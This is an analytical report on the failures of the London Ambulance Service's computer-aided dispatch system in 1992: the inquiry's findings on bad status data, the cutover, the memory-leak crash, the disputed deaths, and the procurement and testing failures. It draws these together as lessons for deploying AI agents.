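# Failed Computer-Aided Emergency Dispatch Systems and Their Lessons for Deploying AI Agents

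## How emergency dispatch works and what an AI agent is

Emergency dispatch is the work between a call for help and the arrival of a vehicle. Control room staff find out what has happened and where, choose and send an ambulance, fire engine or police car, and keep track of the rest of the fleet. Computer-aided dispatch (CAD) is software that supports or performs these tasks. Many British emergency services were considering it by the early 1980s, and some of the systems that followed, in Britain and elsewhere, failed badly enough to prompt official inquiries. The best known broke down at the London Ambulance Service in autumn 1992.

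Organisations are now giving other kinds of work to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software instead of only answering questions. Dispatch services made a similar change decades earlier, while patients depended on them, and investigators documented the failures in detail. Whether their findings apply to agents depends on what the dispatch software did, what agents do, and how good the evidence is about each.

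### The four functions of dispatch

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the product of the official inquiry into the London breakdown, lists four functions. A CAD system performs one or more of them:

1. Call taking: accepting the call and checking the details of the incident, including its location.
2. Choice of vehicle: working out which ambulance to send.
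3. Sending the vehicle: getting the details of the incident to that ambulance.
4. Managing the fleet: mainly, placing suitably equipped and staffed vehicles so that response times stay short.

Fleet management includes choosing where an ambulance waits after it leaves a patient at a hospital, which determines how far it is from the next patient. This work is easy to overlook because no single call triggers it.

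London's size and call volume made dispatch hard. In early 1993 the London Ambulance Service covered just over 600 square miles and 6.8 million residents with 305 emergency ambulances. It took between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency (999) calls a day, or about one a minute.

### One call through the paper system

Before London computerised its dispatch, a control assistant answered the call and wrote the details on a pre-printed form. The assistant found the address in a map book, added the map reference and put the form on a conveyor belt, which carried it to a collection point in the middle of the control room. There a colleague read it, checked whether it duplicated an earlier call, and decided which allocator should have it. Allocators decide which vehicle goes to each incident, and London divided that work into three areas, north-east, north-west and south.

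The allocator worked from an "activation box" that held a form for each vehicle. Crews radioed in their positions and status reports, which gave the stage of a job they had reached or showed that they were free. A radio operator passed these on, and they were recorded on the forms in the box. The allocator chose an ambulance, wrote it on the incident form and handed the form to a dispatcher. The dispatcher telephoned the station if the ambulance was there, or contacted the crew through the radio operator if it was on the road.

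National performance standards, called ORCON, allowed three minutes for the whole sequence and 14 minutes from the call to the ambulance's arrival. So a form had to pass through at least four people in three minutes, while a new emergency came in about every minute, and more often at busy times.

The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found seven weaknesses in this way of working. It also listed CAD features that should overcome most of them.

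| Weakness of the paper system | Feature meant to cure it |
|---|---|
| Callers gave incomplete or wrong locations, and staff had to try one possibility after another in the map books | A computer gazetteer (a searchable index of places) that also identifies public telephone boxes |
| Paper forms had to travel around the room | No paper |
| News of where vehicles were, and which were free, came slowly, from radio reports and allocators' intuition | Prompt updates, automatic in the case of location |
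| Speaking to each crew took time, and at peak hours a queue of orders built up | Orders direct to the ambulance, in simple cases inside one minute |
| Spotting duplicate calls depended on judgement and memory, and staff made mistakes | Software that helps to spot duplicates |
| Call backs, in which someone rings again to ask where the ambulance is, often took control assistants away from their posts to ask an allocator | None listed |
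| Spotting incidents that needed a rapid response unit, the helicopter or a major incident team depended wholly on judgement | Software that helps to spot major incidents |

This is a strong case for automation. Despite the breakdown, the investigators reported unanimous support a few months later for using technology in London's ambulance service, and they recommended that the service continue planning a CAD system. However, the table has an empty cell for call backs because none of the listed features deals with them directly. Call backs increase when ambulances are late, so they are most frequent when a control room is already in trouble.

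### Software that records, recommends or acts

"Automation" in dispatch can mean three things, and it matters a good deal which one a service has bought. The software may only record, storing and displaying information while a person chooses the vehicle. It may recommend a vehicle, which a person can turn down. Or it may act, sending the vehicle it has chosen without waiting for anyone to agree.

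London moved along most of this range between January and October 1992. At first, call takers typed the details into the computer, the gazetteer found the location and a printer produced a slip. Allocators then chose a vehicle from their activation boxes, as they always had, and sent the orders by radio or telephone. In the next phase, the software also tracked the vehicles and sent the orders as data to a terminal in the ambulance. It was still not acting, because the allocator made the choice and the software only delivered it. In the final phase, the software proposed the vehicle. If that vehicle could reach the incident within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the vehicle. An allocator was involved only when no vehicle met the limit.

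Researchers on automation usually divide this range more finely. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues separated four tasks that a machine can take over, which *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) summarises as gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. They added a ten-level scale for how far people remain involved. A system that records gathers information and perhaps does some of the analysis. One that recommends also helps to select a decision, but a person makes the final choice.

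According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), the evidence suggests that automating information gathering, analysis and action brings more benefits, fewer problems and readier acceptance than automating decisions. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) groups action with decisions instead. In its account, automated gathering and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even at a reliability as low as 70%, while the usefulness of automated decisions and actions depends more on whether people's trust matches the machine's actual reliability. One plausible reason for the disagreement is that delivering an order a person has chosen is very different from delivering one that nobody has looked at.

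By these definitions, London's final design was a recommending system because a call taker had to accept each proposal, but in practice it was much closer to an acting one. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry says the design aimed to have the software propose vehicles "without any human interaction (in the majority of cases)", and on the day of the full launch the service chose to use only the vehicles that the software proposed. A call taker in that position can decline a proposal but has no better vehicle to offer. Whether software recommends or acts therefore depends less on the wording of the screen than on whether the user has the information, time and permission to reject a proposal.

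London later left more of the choice of vehicle to people. *Data for Ambulance Dispatch* (Drake, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) reports observations from the city's control room in 2017, where teams of allocators decided which vehicle to send, using software that tracked each ambulance by satellite. Call handlers worked from scripted question cards on a screen but still used common sense to classify calls.

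### What an AI agent is

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s, and the leading companies still differ. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent more fully as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through several steps with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. According to that paper, the important difference from earlier generative AI is that agents can act and directly affect the systems they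 connect to.

As a working definition, an AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools towards a goal, with limited human direction. The tools might be a web browser, a store of memory or control of a computer's screen and keyboard. Developers call the tools, and the code that connects them to the model, "scaffolding". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the term with the example of Manus AI, an agent that can search the web, write software and buy things online.

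Suppose someone needs a new dishwasher filter by Friday for less than £20. A shopping-list app records the need. A shop's website recommends three filters and leaves the buyer to order one. An AI agent takes a request written in ordinary language, looks up the model number, compares sellers, fills in the address and pays. If the cheapest seller has no stock, the agent tries the next one, even though nobody mentioned that possibility.

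That last step separates agents from both the shop's website and the dispatch software of 1992. London's program followed a fixed rule and always proposed what its information showed to be the nearest available vehicle with the right status. An agent works out its own sequence of steps and may choose a different sequence next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose AI systems can give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs.

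An agent does not have to act alone, however. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The paper defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, when the agent is most autonomous, observer. If the filter-buying agent must ask before it pays, it only recommends at that step, however capable it is. London's call takers in the final phase were formally approvers, but in practice their role was closer to that of observers.

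Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from the range of things it can do. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may stop repeatedly for feedback. A company needs to consider both to know how much it has delegated to an agent.

The term "agentic AI" gets confused with "AI agent". The OECD, an intergovernmental body, summarised its 2026 paper on the subject in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. The summary reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over longer periods, so a single agent buying a filter would not count.

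### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on dispatch failures and on AI agents comes from inquiries, audits, academic studies, trials, incident reports and surveys, and each type of source has its own gaps.

An official inquiry can trace causes more closely than any other source because investigators have access to the minutes, the contracts and the people involved, but it covers only failures and takes place after the outcome is known. The London investigators acknowledged this, writing "with hindsight" about warnings from rival bidders and technical reviews that nobody had commissioned. Some of their evidence was also thin. They called the evidence that crews had misused the system circumstantial, and they relied on hearsay about the software's slowness because they had never seen it under a full load. They reported to the health authority that managed the ambulance service,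 even though the authority's own supervision was in question. Inquiries provide little information about services where things went tolerably well. The ambulance services of the West Midlands, Oxford and Surrey already had computer systems in the autumn of 1990, but the London findings mention them mostly as options that London had turned down.

Audits include programmes that have not collapsed and can compare their costs and dates with the original plans, but auditors depend heavily on managers' written records and may learn little about a bad night in the control room. Academic studies can explain how people actually do the work, but usually at only one or two sites, which may not be typical. Drake and colleagues, for instance, based their description of London dispatch on a visit to one control room and a single shift in a response car.

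A trial compares people or systems under set conditions. This makes it the best evidence that a tool caused a difference, but the conditions are often more orderly than those of real work. AI systems in particular tend to do better in controlled tests than in use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

Incident reports prove that a given failure can happen, but they cannot show how often it does, because nobody files a report on the runs that went smoothly. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry similarly complained that the press found mishaps more newsworthy than uneventful journeys. Its report states that London's ambulance service received about 100 written complaints a week, a small number compared with the roughly 35,000 patient journeys it made in the same week. Such rates are easy to get wrong, though. The investigators printed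 this one as 0.003%, but the correct figure is nearly 0.3%, a hundred times higher.

Surveys cover many people and ordinary working conditions, but they record what people believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which software developers thought AI was making them more productive, although it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. AI tools have changed a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to how agents affect programmers now. The study is still a good reason to treat survey answers about time saved as impressions rather than measurements.

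## The London inquiry on the failures of October and November 1992

The London Ambulance Service began the final phase of its CAD system on the morning of Monday 26 October 1992 and gave it up the following afternoon. On 4 November the parts that staff were still using crashed for a different reason, and the control room went back to paper. Three people investigated both failures: Don Page, who ran the South Yorkshire ambulance service; Paul Williams, a computer auditor; and Dennis Boyd, a former chief conciliation officer at ACAS, a public body that helps settle industrial disputes. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, their terms of reference covered the purchase of the system as well as its collapse.

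The inquiry team found that the software ran the same way on 26 October as in the preceding weeks, when the service was slow but working. That morning, managers changed how people worked with it.

### What changed at the cutover

In the months before London's ambulance service began to depend on the new way of working, each of its three divisions had an allocator who worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. If the screen showed an ambulance as busy but the crew radioed that it was free, the team could correct the record or override the software's suggestion. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry puts the cutover at 07:00 on 26 October, while *Ambulance chief quits after patients die in computer failure* (Mackinnon and Goodwin, 1992) puts it at 3am.

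| Before the cutover | After the cutover |
|---|---|
| Printed copies of calls, and activation boxes | No paper |
| Allocators worked alongside radio operators | Allocators worked apart from radio operators and from the staff who resolved exception messages, in a rearranged room |
| Three divisions | One London-wide pool of vehicles |
| Allocators could override the software | Staff used only the vehicles that the software proposed |
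| Allocators chose every vehicle | Some call takers could send a vehicle themselves if the nearest was less than 11 minutes away |

Each change took away a chance to notice a mistake. A paper form stays on the desk until someone deals with it, but an entry on a full screen can scroll out of sight. The new layout also separated people who had been solving problems together for months. The investigators doubted that human operators could control the London-wide pool without splitting the area into divisions. They called the decision to rely only on computer-proposed vehicles "a high risk move". The service made all these changes on one morning, so nobody can say how much harm each one did.

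Managers put the system into operation with 81 known faults still open. The service graded two of these as severe enough that the system would not work in live use until they were fixed, and another 44 as meaning a poorer service to patients. In *Software failure 'may be behind ambulance crisis'* (Watts and Mackinnon, 1992), Robin Bloomfield, a consultant who had advised the government on the safety of computer-controlled systems, could see no backup except an expectation that people would make their own arrangements if the system failed.

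### Why the software had the wrong information

To propose the nearest free ambulance, the software needed the location and status of every ambulance. A tracking system called Datatrak supplied the locations, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle as each job progressed.

The system's records of ambulance locations and crew statuses were wrong for several reasons. Crews busy with a patient forgot to press a status button, or pressed it in a radio black spot. At the start of a shift, so many crews logged on at once that they jammed the radio channel. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Sometimes the terminal in the ambulance showed the correct status while the control room's screen showed another. The software also failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet because of a formula error that was not corrected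 until October 1992. The investigators thought some crews probably misreported on purpose, but that this did no more damage than the transmission faults.

Most of these errors were small, but each job needed several status reports, and one missing report could make the record wrong. If a job had not gone through the full sequence of amber, red and green, the software put it back on the list of incidents awaiting attention, even though an ambulance had already dealt with it.

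The reliabilities in this example are invented. Suppose each job needs four status reports, and each report independently has a 98% chance of arriving. The chance that all four arrive is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. If London's 305 emergency ambulances each do one job, about 24 of them will have a wrong record. If each report has only a 95% chance of arriving, the chance that all four arrive falls to 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and about 57 ambulances will have a wrong record.

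Real errors would have been spread less evenly than in this example, because they clustered at shift changes and in black spots, and not all 305 ambulances were on the road at once. But the example shows why 98% is worse than it sounds. It means about eight wrong records in each division. An allocator working with a radio operator could probably follow those up, but after the cutover they were much more likely to stay in the system.

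### How errors became late ambulances

Staff coped at 07:00, when there were few calls. As the morning went on, errors built up faster than staff could correct them, and each kind of problem made the others worse. The invented example below traces the effects of one missing report, and every mechanism in it comes from the inquiry's account.

1. A crew leaves its patient at a hospital, but the message that it is free never arrives. On the control room's screens the ambulance is still busy.
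2. Someone collapses two streets away. The software proposes the nearest ambulance that it lists as free, which is several miles off.
3. The missing report produces an exception message, and the finished job goes back on the list of incidents awaiting attention. Staff now have two more entries to deal with, and neither is a new emergency.
4. As these lists grow, the software slows down and older entries scroll off the top of the screen. Exception messages that nobody resolves generate more exception messages.
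5. With fewer ambulances listed as free, the software has to consider vehicles further away. Working out their journey times takes more computing, so each proposal takes longer to appear.
6. The patient's family calls back to ask where the ambulance is. While a call taker answers them, somebody with a new emergency waits in the queue.
7. The crew arrives late after a long drive and faces an angry family. Frustrated crews may press the buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle from the one assigned, which makes the records worse for the next call.

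Some of what control room staff did as they worked hard to keep up made matters worse. When an allocator clicked on a vehicle, the software reserved it, so nobody else could send it while the allocator tried to reach the crew. One allocator reportedly assigned vehicles without ever sending them out. At one stage, summaries of waiting incidents scrolled past so quickly that allocators lost time trying to keep them on the screen. Someone also cleared the whole queue of exception messages to speed up the system, and the investigators thought this probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

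In the month before 26 October, frustrated crews had been talking to the control room more by radio, which clogged the channels and made data messages fail more often. That day, staff had instructions to keep voice contact to a minimum. More orders then reached ambulances as data, but many were wrong or sent a second ambulance to the same patient, and crews and control staff were no longer talking enough to correct them. A manager who watched only the rate of successful messages would have thought the system was improving.

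### Whether there were too many calls

London's ambulances were often late before the cutover. Provisional figures in Hansard show that only 64% arrived within 14 minutes in 1991–92, against a standard of 95%. The cutover made this far worse. *Failure Of A Computer System*, in which Cunio summarises a 1994 seminar by Williams, puts the share that arrived within 14 minutes at under 20%. The average ringing time before a call was answered peaked at about 10 minutes on 26 October.

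The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found no evidence that demand had been unusually high, which was the first official explanation for the October failure. Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, had told the House of Commons on 28 October that there had been "exceptional circumstances", including a dramatic increase in calls (Hansard, 1992). On both days the service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for October. After adjusting for the extra repeat calls, the investigators found that calls were only 6% above the month's average.

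The adjusted number of calls is a better guide to demand than the number of patients, which counts only the people whom ambulances carried. The number of patients would fall if families gave up waiting and drove to hospital, and one MP told the Commons of a husband who had done so after 45 minutes. Any error in the adjusted number of calls probably makes it too high, because the system failed to identify some duplicate calls and these could have been counted as new incidents. Demand on those two days was therefore close to normal. When the inquiry reported in February 1993, Bottomley conceded that the earlier explanation was "not strictly accurate", according to Hansard (1993).

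There was a real rise in calls, but it was mostly a result of the failure. Another illustration shows how call backs can multiply. Suppose each call leads on average to *m* further calls, and each of those leads to *m* more. As long as *m* is less than 1, the total for each original call is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.2, 1,000 emergencies produce 1,250 calls. If it is 0.5, they produce 2,000. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 180 calls, but going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 500, so the same increase in lateness adds more calls when the service is already late. If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the queue would grow until callers gave up or the ambulances caught up.

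This formula can explain only part of what happened. Even with the call backs, the number of calls on both days stayed inside the range that the investigators expected on 95 days out of 100. So *m* cannot have been very high over the two days as a whole, although it may have been at the worst hours. The investigators blamed the average wait of 10 minutes on a slow system and a shortage of call takers. Some call takers now also had to send ambulances, which probably made the waits longer.

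### Why the investigators said the computer had not failed

The investigators concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer system "did what it had been designed to do". Its rule was to propose the nearest available ambulance. If its records wrongly listed an ambulance three minutes away as busy, it followed that rule correctly by proposing a free one nine minutes away. The fault was in the design, which needed nearly perfect information and could not cope well without it. Later academic studies treat the expectation of such information as a false domain assumption, meaning something that the designers took to be true of the world but that the software could not make true.

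The 11-minute limit did not protect patients from this kind of error, because it only limited how far away the proposed ambulance could be, and the more common problem was that a better ambulance was missing from the list. In the example above, the proposed ambulance was nine minutes away, so a call taker could have accepted it without any allocator looking at the proposal.

Taken alone, though, the finding understates the software's faults. The software sometimes failed to propose the nearest vehicle even when its information was right, and it missed duplicate calls. It also misread status messages from the ambulances, which was one of the two most serious unresolved faults, so it caused some of the bad information itself. The investigators acknowledged errors in the allocation routine but believed that wrong locations and statuses caused most of the bad choices.

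A month before the cutover, the government had defended the system with a similar argument. In a letter of 28 September, Tom Sackville, a junior health minister, wrote that the problem was "behavioural rather than technical" and blamed crews for failing to report their status. Nigel Spearing, the MP who received the letter, later read it out in a debate (Hansard, 1993). Sackville and the investigators agreed that the computer largely worked but had poor information. Sackville concluded that the crews had to change, whereas the investigators concluded that managers should have expected missing reports because there had already been many during the months of partial use.

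Later events support the investigators' conclusions. On the afternoon of 27 October the control room returned to its earlier method, with printed calls, voice contact and more choice for the ambulance stations. (Bottomley told the Commons that voice contact returned at 11pm on 28 October.) The same software then worked reasonably well for a week. The comparison is imperfect because the service also put more call takers on each shift, but the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that crews or an unusual rush of calls had caused the collapse.

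### The crash of 4 November

Shortly after 2am on 4 November, the system slowed and then locked up. Staff restarted their workstations, as the software company had taught them, but this did not help. They could no longer print the details of calls or send orders through the computer. They listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, and then went back to paper, radio and telephone.

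The cause was a memory leak. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little of the file server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle and never released it, until none was left. The investigators blamed carelessness and poor checking of software changes, but thought ordinary testing would probably have missed the error. That seems right, because London's ambulances made about half a million emergency patient journeys a year, or nearly 29,000 in three weeks, so an afternoon's test would have used only a tiny part of the memory.

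A standby server should have taken over, but the software company had set up the switch to it only for the full paperless system, not for the version with printers that the service was using. The original design had no printers. The service added them hurriedly in January 1992, as a temporary measure, so that it would have something working by the launch date it had already announced.

It is doubtful that the fallback to the standby servers would have worked even on 26 October. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry says that the switch "arguably would have activated" if the paperless system had crashed, but it found no record that anyone had tested it. Another part of the same report says the standby servers were not fully set up by then. Cunio's account of the Williams seminar says that nobody had even connected the backup. The accounts differ on how much equipment was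 in place, but none contains evidence from a test that the fallback worked.

In November the computer failed completely, but this caused much less disruption than the October breakdown. The failure came at a quiet hour, staff could recover the calls from the voice recordings, and they had been working with paper and radio all week. On 26 October the computer had kept running, so there was no single point at which everyone knew to stop using it.

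### The dispute over deaths

Nobody knows how many people died because of the October delays. Press reports mentioned waits of up to 11 hours, and one MP told the Commons about a 92-year-old woman who had waited seven hours. Bottomley replied that the facts did not support some of the stories about that day.

The most common figure is 20 deaths, which came from the ambulance workers' union, NUPE. Chris Humphreys, a union official, told Mackinnon and Goodwin that the number was hard to verify but could be as high as 20. The next day Watts and Mackinnon gave a range of 10 to 20, and other media reports went up to 30. *A matter of life and death*, an editorial in The Independent, said the number might be two or 20. Later accounts left out much of this uncertainty. *Safety failure*, an academic account, states that the collapse "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives". Cunio, however,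 describes at least 20 deaths as associated with the failure but not proven to result from it.

The inquiry reported that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases involving the ambulance service since November 1991, and that none had blamed the service for a death. It asked every news outlet that had run stories about deaths to make this clear. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* adds that two cases were still outstanding. *Ambulance chiefs face attack over computer failure* (Watts, 1993) says the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, but the inquiry's count starts almost a year before the breakdown, so its 26 cases are not a list of people who died on 26 and 27 October.

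The coroners' record also cannot show that the delays caused no deaths. A coroner decides what caused one death, and many people who urgently need an ambulance are already close to dying. Suppose a patient in cardiac arrest has a 10% chance of survival if the ambulance is prompt and a 5% chance if it is late. Among 100 such patients, late ambulances would cause about five more deaths. Yet a coroner who looked at any one of the deaths would find that the patient would probably have died even if the ambulance had been prompt. Sackville likewise said in a written answer of 10 November 1992 that it was difficult to estimate how far delays had contributed to the deaths of seriously ill patients (Hansard, 1992).

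It would have been better to compare deaths among emergency patients on those two days with deaths on similar days, but the inquiry's discussion of the subject contains no such comparison. Without one, the figure of 20 is only an upper guess by a union official who admitted it was hard to check. The coroners' findings are firmer evidence, but on a narrower question. Given how long some people waited, the delays probably did some serious harm.

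The deaths that people blamed on the cutover are also difficult to separate from those they blamed on the service in general. The union claimed that delays had led to 45 deaths while the system was only partly in use. Spearing had a list from local newspapers of more than 40 delays associated with a death between January 1992 and the October failure, but he told the Commons that the delays had not necessarily caused the deaths. Individual cases were also in dispute. Some claimed that a 14-year-old boy had died of an asthma attack after waiting 45 minutes, while the ambulance service said it had dealt with the call in 28 minutes, twice the target.

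Some accounts of the London failure also confuse it with a later death. McGrath explains in *The Golden Circle* that 11-year-old Nasima Begum died in June 1994 after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. By then the control room had been working by hand for more than a year and a half, and the inquiry into that case criticised the service for having almost no modern technology.

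## The London inquiry on specification, timetable and staff confidence

The dispatch system that London's ambulance service introduced failed in October 1992. The service had begun planning it two years earlier, just after abandoning another system, which International Aeradio had been building under a 1987 contract worth £3,293,620, according to Hansard (1990). That first system failed load tests, which check whether software can handle the expected volume of work, on 26 June and 13 September 1990. Its total cost is unclear. In November 1992 a minister gave a figure of £1.8 million, recorded in Hansard, while the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry put the funding at about £7.5 million. Because of these tests, the service abandoned an inadequate system before any patient depended on it, but the second system never passed an equivalent test.

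Meanwhile the service was getting slower. Ambulances met the 14-minute standard for 85% of emergency calls in 1987–88, 74% in 1990–91 and 64% in 1991–92. These figures probably understate performance because they include calls that needed no ambulance, but the decline was steep. Other cities did far better, and Hansard (1992) gives 97.4% for Greater Manchester. John Wilby became London's chief executive in August 1990, and the new management saw a CAD system as the main way to catch up.

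### A specification that needed perfect conditions

A contract analyst wrote most of the specification with help from the service's systems manager, and they finished it in February 1991. It was so prescriptive that suppliers had little room to propose alternatives. Yet it included little detail on how the dispatch software would connect to the radio system, a serious gap because the design depended on data messages from ambulances.

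The investigators found no evidence that anyone had formally signed off the specification. A signature would have made someone responsible for confirming that it described what the service needed, and would have set a fixed version for judging later changes. Changes to the requirements of London's first system were still delaying a financial settlement with its supplier in 1993.

Ambulance crews knew best how often a crew with a sick patient would forget to press a button, but they had little part in the specification or in a companion paper on how they would have to work. Managers were not solely at fault, because they invited union representatives to take part and the unions were reluctant at first.

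The design required nearly perfect information about every ambulance. It also required staff to trust the software completely, because it would work less well if they regularly tried to second-guess it. To earn that trust, the investigators wrote, the system would have to "work perfectly all of the time". A few early faults could do lasting damage by giving staff good reason to intervene, which the design treated as another source of error.

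Managers rejected a staged rollout, in which staff would prove each step in use before the next began, because they believed that only full automation in one phase would bring the faster response times they had planned. They also turned down three existing systems. Surrey's covered only the first part of the work, Oxford's supplier was unwilling to adapt a product designed for fire brigades, and the West Midlands' own computer staff seemed too few to support London as well. Each objection was reasonable, but by turning down all three systems, London committed itself to new software that went further than anything another British emergency service had attempted.

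### The cheapest bid

The service advertised for suppliers on 7 February 1991 and wanted the whole system working by 8 January 1992. Arthur Andersen, a consultancy, had advised the chief executive to allow 19 months from specification to launch for a packaged system, and significantly longer if no package was suitable. The service had no package, but its timetable allowed about 15 months from the start of work on the specification. It did not sign the contract with the software company until August 1991, about five months before the deadline.

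Thirty-five companies expressed interest. Most of those that met the project team questioned the deadline, and the team told them it was not negotiable. Seventeen then submitted full proposals for all or part of the system. The official scoring scheme ranked eight factors, with the ability to do the job first, the timetable sixth and cost seventh. It gave no specific weight to experience of building dispatch systems. In practice, the timetable worked as a veto, because no proposal that would have missed the deadline reached the shortlist.

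Some suppliers offered a basic system by January 1992, with the rest to follow in 1993. The winning consortium promised the full system on time. Its members were Apricot, a computer manufacturer; Systems Options, a small software house; and Datatrak, which supplied the vehicle tracking. Its bid of £937,463 was about £700,000 below the next lowest, and the health authority's rules favoured the lowest tender unless there were "good and sufficient reasons to the contrary".

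Only £35,000 of the bid, less than 4%, was for the dispatch software. Systems Options would also earn a margin on the hardware, but the investigators still took the figure as a clear sign that the company had underestimated the work. The selection papers contain no evidence that anyone asked why the software was so cheap. When bidders have to guess how hard a job is and the lowest bid wins, the winner is often the one who underestimated the work most, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

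The people choosing the supplier were poorly placed to notice this. The systems manager was a career ambulance man who knew that Wilby meant to replace him. The health authority's purchasing officer had no background in computing, but the service's Board probably thought she had checked the technical side. London took comfort from the involvement of Apricot, a much larger company than Systems Options, and assumed that Apricot had vetted its partner. Apricot had not done so, and it declined to lead the project, so Systems Options reluctantly became the lead contractor.

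A more expensive supplier would probably not have saved the project. Several other bidders also said they could meet the requirement and the date, and the investigators believed that no software house could have delivered a workable system under those conditions. Systems Options won the job on price, but the deadline and the scale of the design did more to make the job impossible. Hansard (1993) records that the health service later required central approval for new computer schemes costing more than £1 million. London's winning bid would have been just under that limit, although the system ended up costing about £1.5 million.

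### Where each warning stopped

People inside and outside the service saw many of these problems early, and several put their concerns in writing. The inquiry's account shows how far each warning got.

| Date | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1990 | Arthur Andersen advised 19 months even for a packaged system | With the chief executive. The director in charge of the project never saw the report |
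| Spring 1991 | Most suppliers questioned the deadline | With the project team. The Board did not know |
| May 1991 | An outside reviewer of the tender said management should explicitly endorse the choice of new software over an existing system | Board members received the review only after the meeting that approved the purchase |
| 24 May 1991 | Staffordshire's fire service, a customer of Systems Options, doubted that the company could keep delivering on time | With the ambulance service's systems team, four days before the Board approved the purchase |
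| 17 June 1991 | The project group noted that it had six months for work that usually took about 18, no full-time staff and no time for revision | In the group's own minutes |
| November 1991 | A review requested by the Board found no time to redo faulty work | The reviewer still recommended keeping the date, to maintain pressure on suppliers |
| March 1992 | A second review reported almost daily failures in the radio interface and called for tests of the communications under load | With the chief executive, who drew on it for a report to the health authority. The Board never received it |
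| During 1992 | The health authority's general manager repeatedly raised concerns | The authority accepted the chief executive's assurances |

No single person blocked all of these warnings. The June 1991 minutes are the oddest case, because the group that recorded the problems was also running the project, and there is no evidence that it followed up on any of them. Cunio says that fire services warned the management board about Systems Options, but Board members told the inquiry that they had never heard of the unfavourable reference. According to the inquiry report's more detailed account, which is probably right, the warning reached the ambulance service but went no higher than its computer staff.

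On the day the report came out, Jim Harris, who chaired the Board, argued in LBC/IRN's *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993) that the Board had acted properly by questioning managers, who had assured it that the system and staff were ready. His defence has some merit. Wilby had set the budget and the deadline without discussing them with the Board, and the paper recommending the purchase said that Systems Options had developed systems for police and fire services without explaining that these were for administration. But the Board had itself asked for the March 1992 review, and members could have followed up when it did not arrive.

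In a report to the health authority dated 1 April 1992, Wilby wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest" that the complete software would prove unreliable. The investigators called this negative assurance and said that a system on which lives depend needs positive assurance, meaning evidence from tests that it works.

The difference is easy to show with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the software is reliable. If nobody tests the complete system, there will be no test evidence against it whether it is reliable or not, so the chance stays at 50%. Now suppose that it passes a test that reliable software always passes and unreliable software passes one time in five. The chance that it is reliable rises to

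0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

London's position was worse than having no evidence, because the review Wilby was drawing on had reported those almost daily failures. The same letter did say that the communications needed testing, and that there should be no further operational steps until the project team had fully tested and approved the system. The service did not keep to this sensible condition.

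Before the cutover, Wilby gave the health authority "categorical assurances" that the system would succeed, a junior minister told the Commons, according to Hansard. The authority had doubts about his performance and, according to The Independent, had decided to remove him before the collapse. But it never commissioned a technical review to check his claims.

Critics outside management also had trouble getting a hearing. Stuart Barber, a union officer, told The Independent that Board members and regional managers had turned down 12 requests for a meeting. The MP Nigel Spearing did get an hour with Harris on 14 September. Spearing said he had warned that starting the system and new staff rosters together in October would be gambling with Londoners' lives.

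### Testing a system that kept changing

By mid-December 1991 it was clear that the system would not be ready in January. The service put the call-taking software and gazetteer into use anyway, with printers added, and this partial system was broadly successful. But screens froze, the server sometimes failed, and staff once sent no ambulance to an incident because someone had switched off the printer that held its details.

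Vehicle tracking and electronic status reports came next. The service tried them first in its North East Division, where it thought crews were most supportive, so early results there probably made the system look better than it was. Mackinnon and Goodwin report that an attempt to introduce the system partially in March collapsed. Managers had improvised the stages of the rollout after missing the deadline, and they moved on before the earlier parts were stable.

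The software also kept changing. Systems Options was supposed to handle every fault or change through a numbered form called a Project Issue Report but, keen to please users, it often made changes on the spot without telling the project group. These changes could introduce new faults into software that had already passed its tests, and they made the official fault count hard to interpret. By the cutover, the service had closed about 95% of the 1,513 reports, leaving 81 faults open, but unrecorded changes could have caused faults that were never reported.

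Nobody ever tested the complete system. The first attempt at functional and load tests, in January 1992, was inconclusive because parts were missing, and later tests covered one component at a time. Sackville, the junior health minister, told the Commons in November 1992 that the components had been tested on dummy data. They may well have been, but such tests could not show what would happen when late status reports produced exception messages that slowed the software down.

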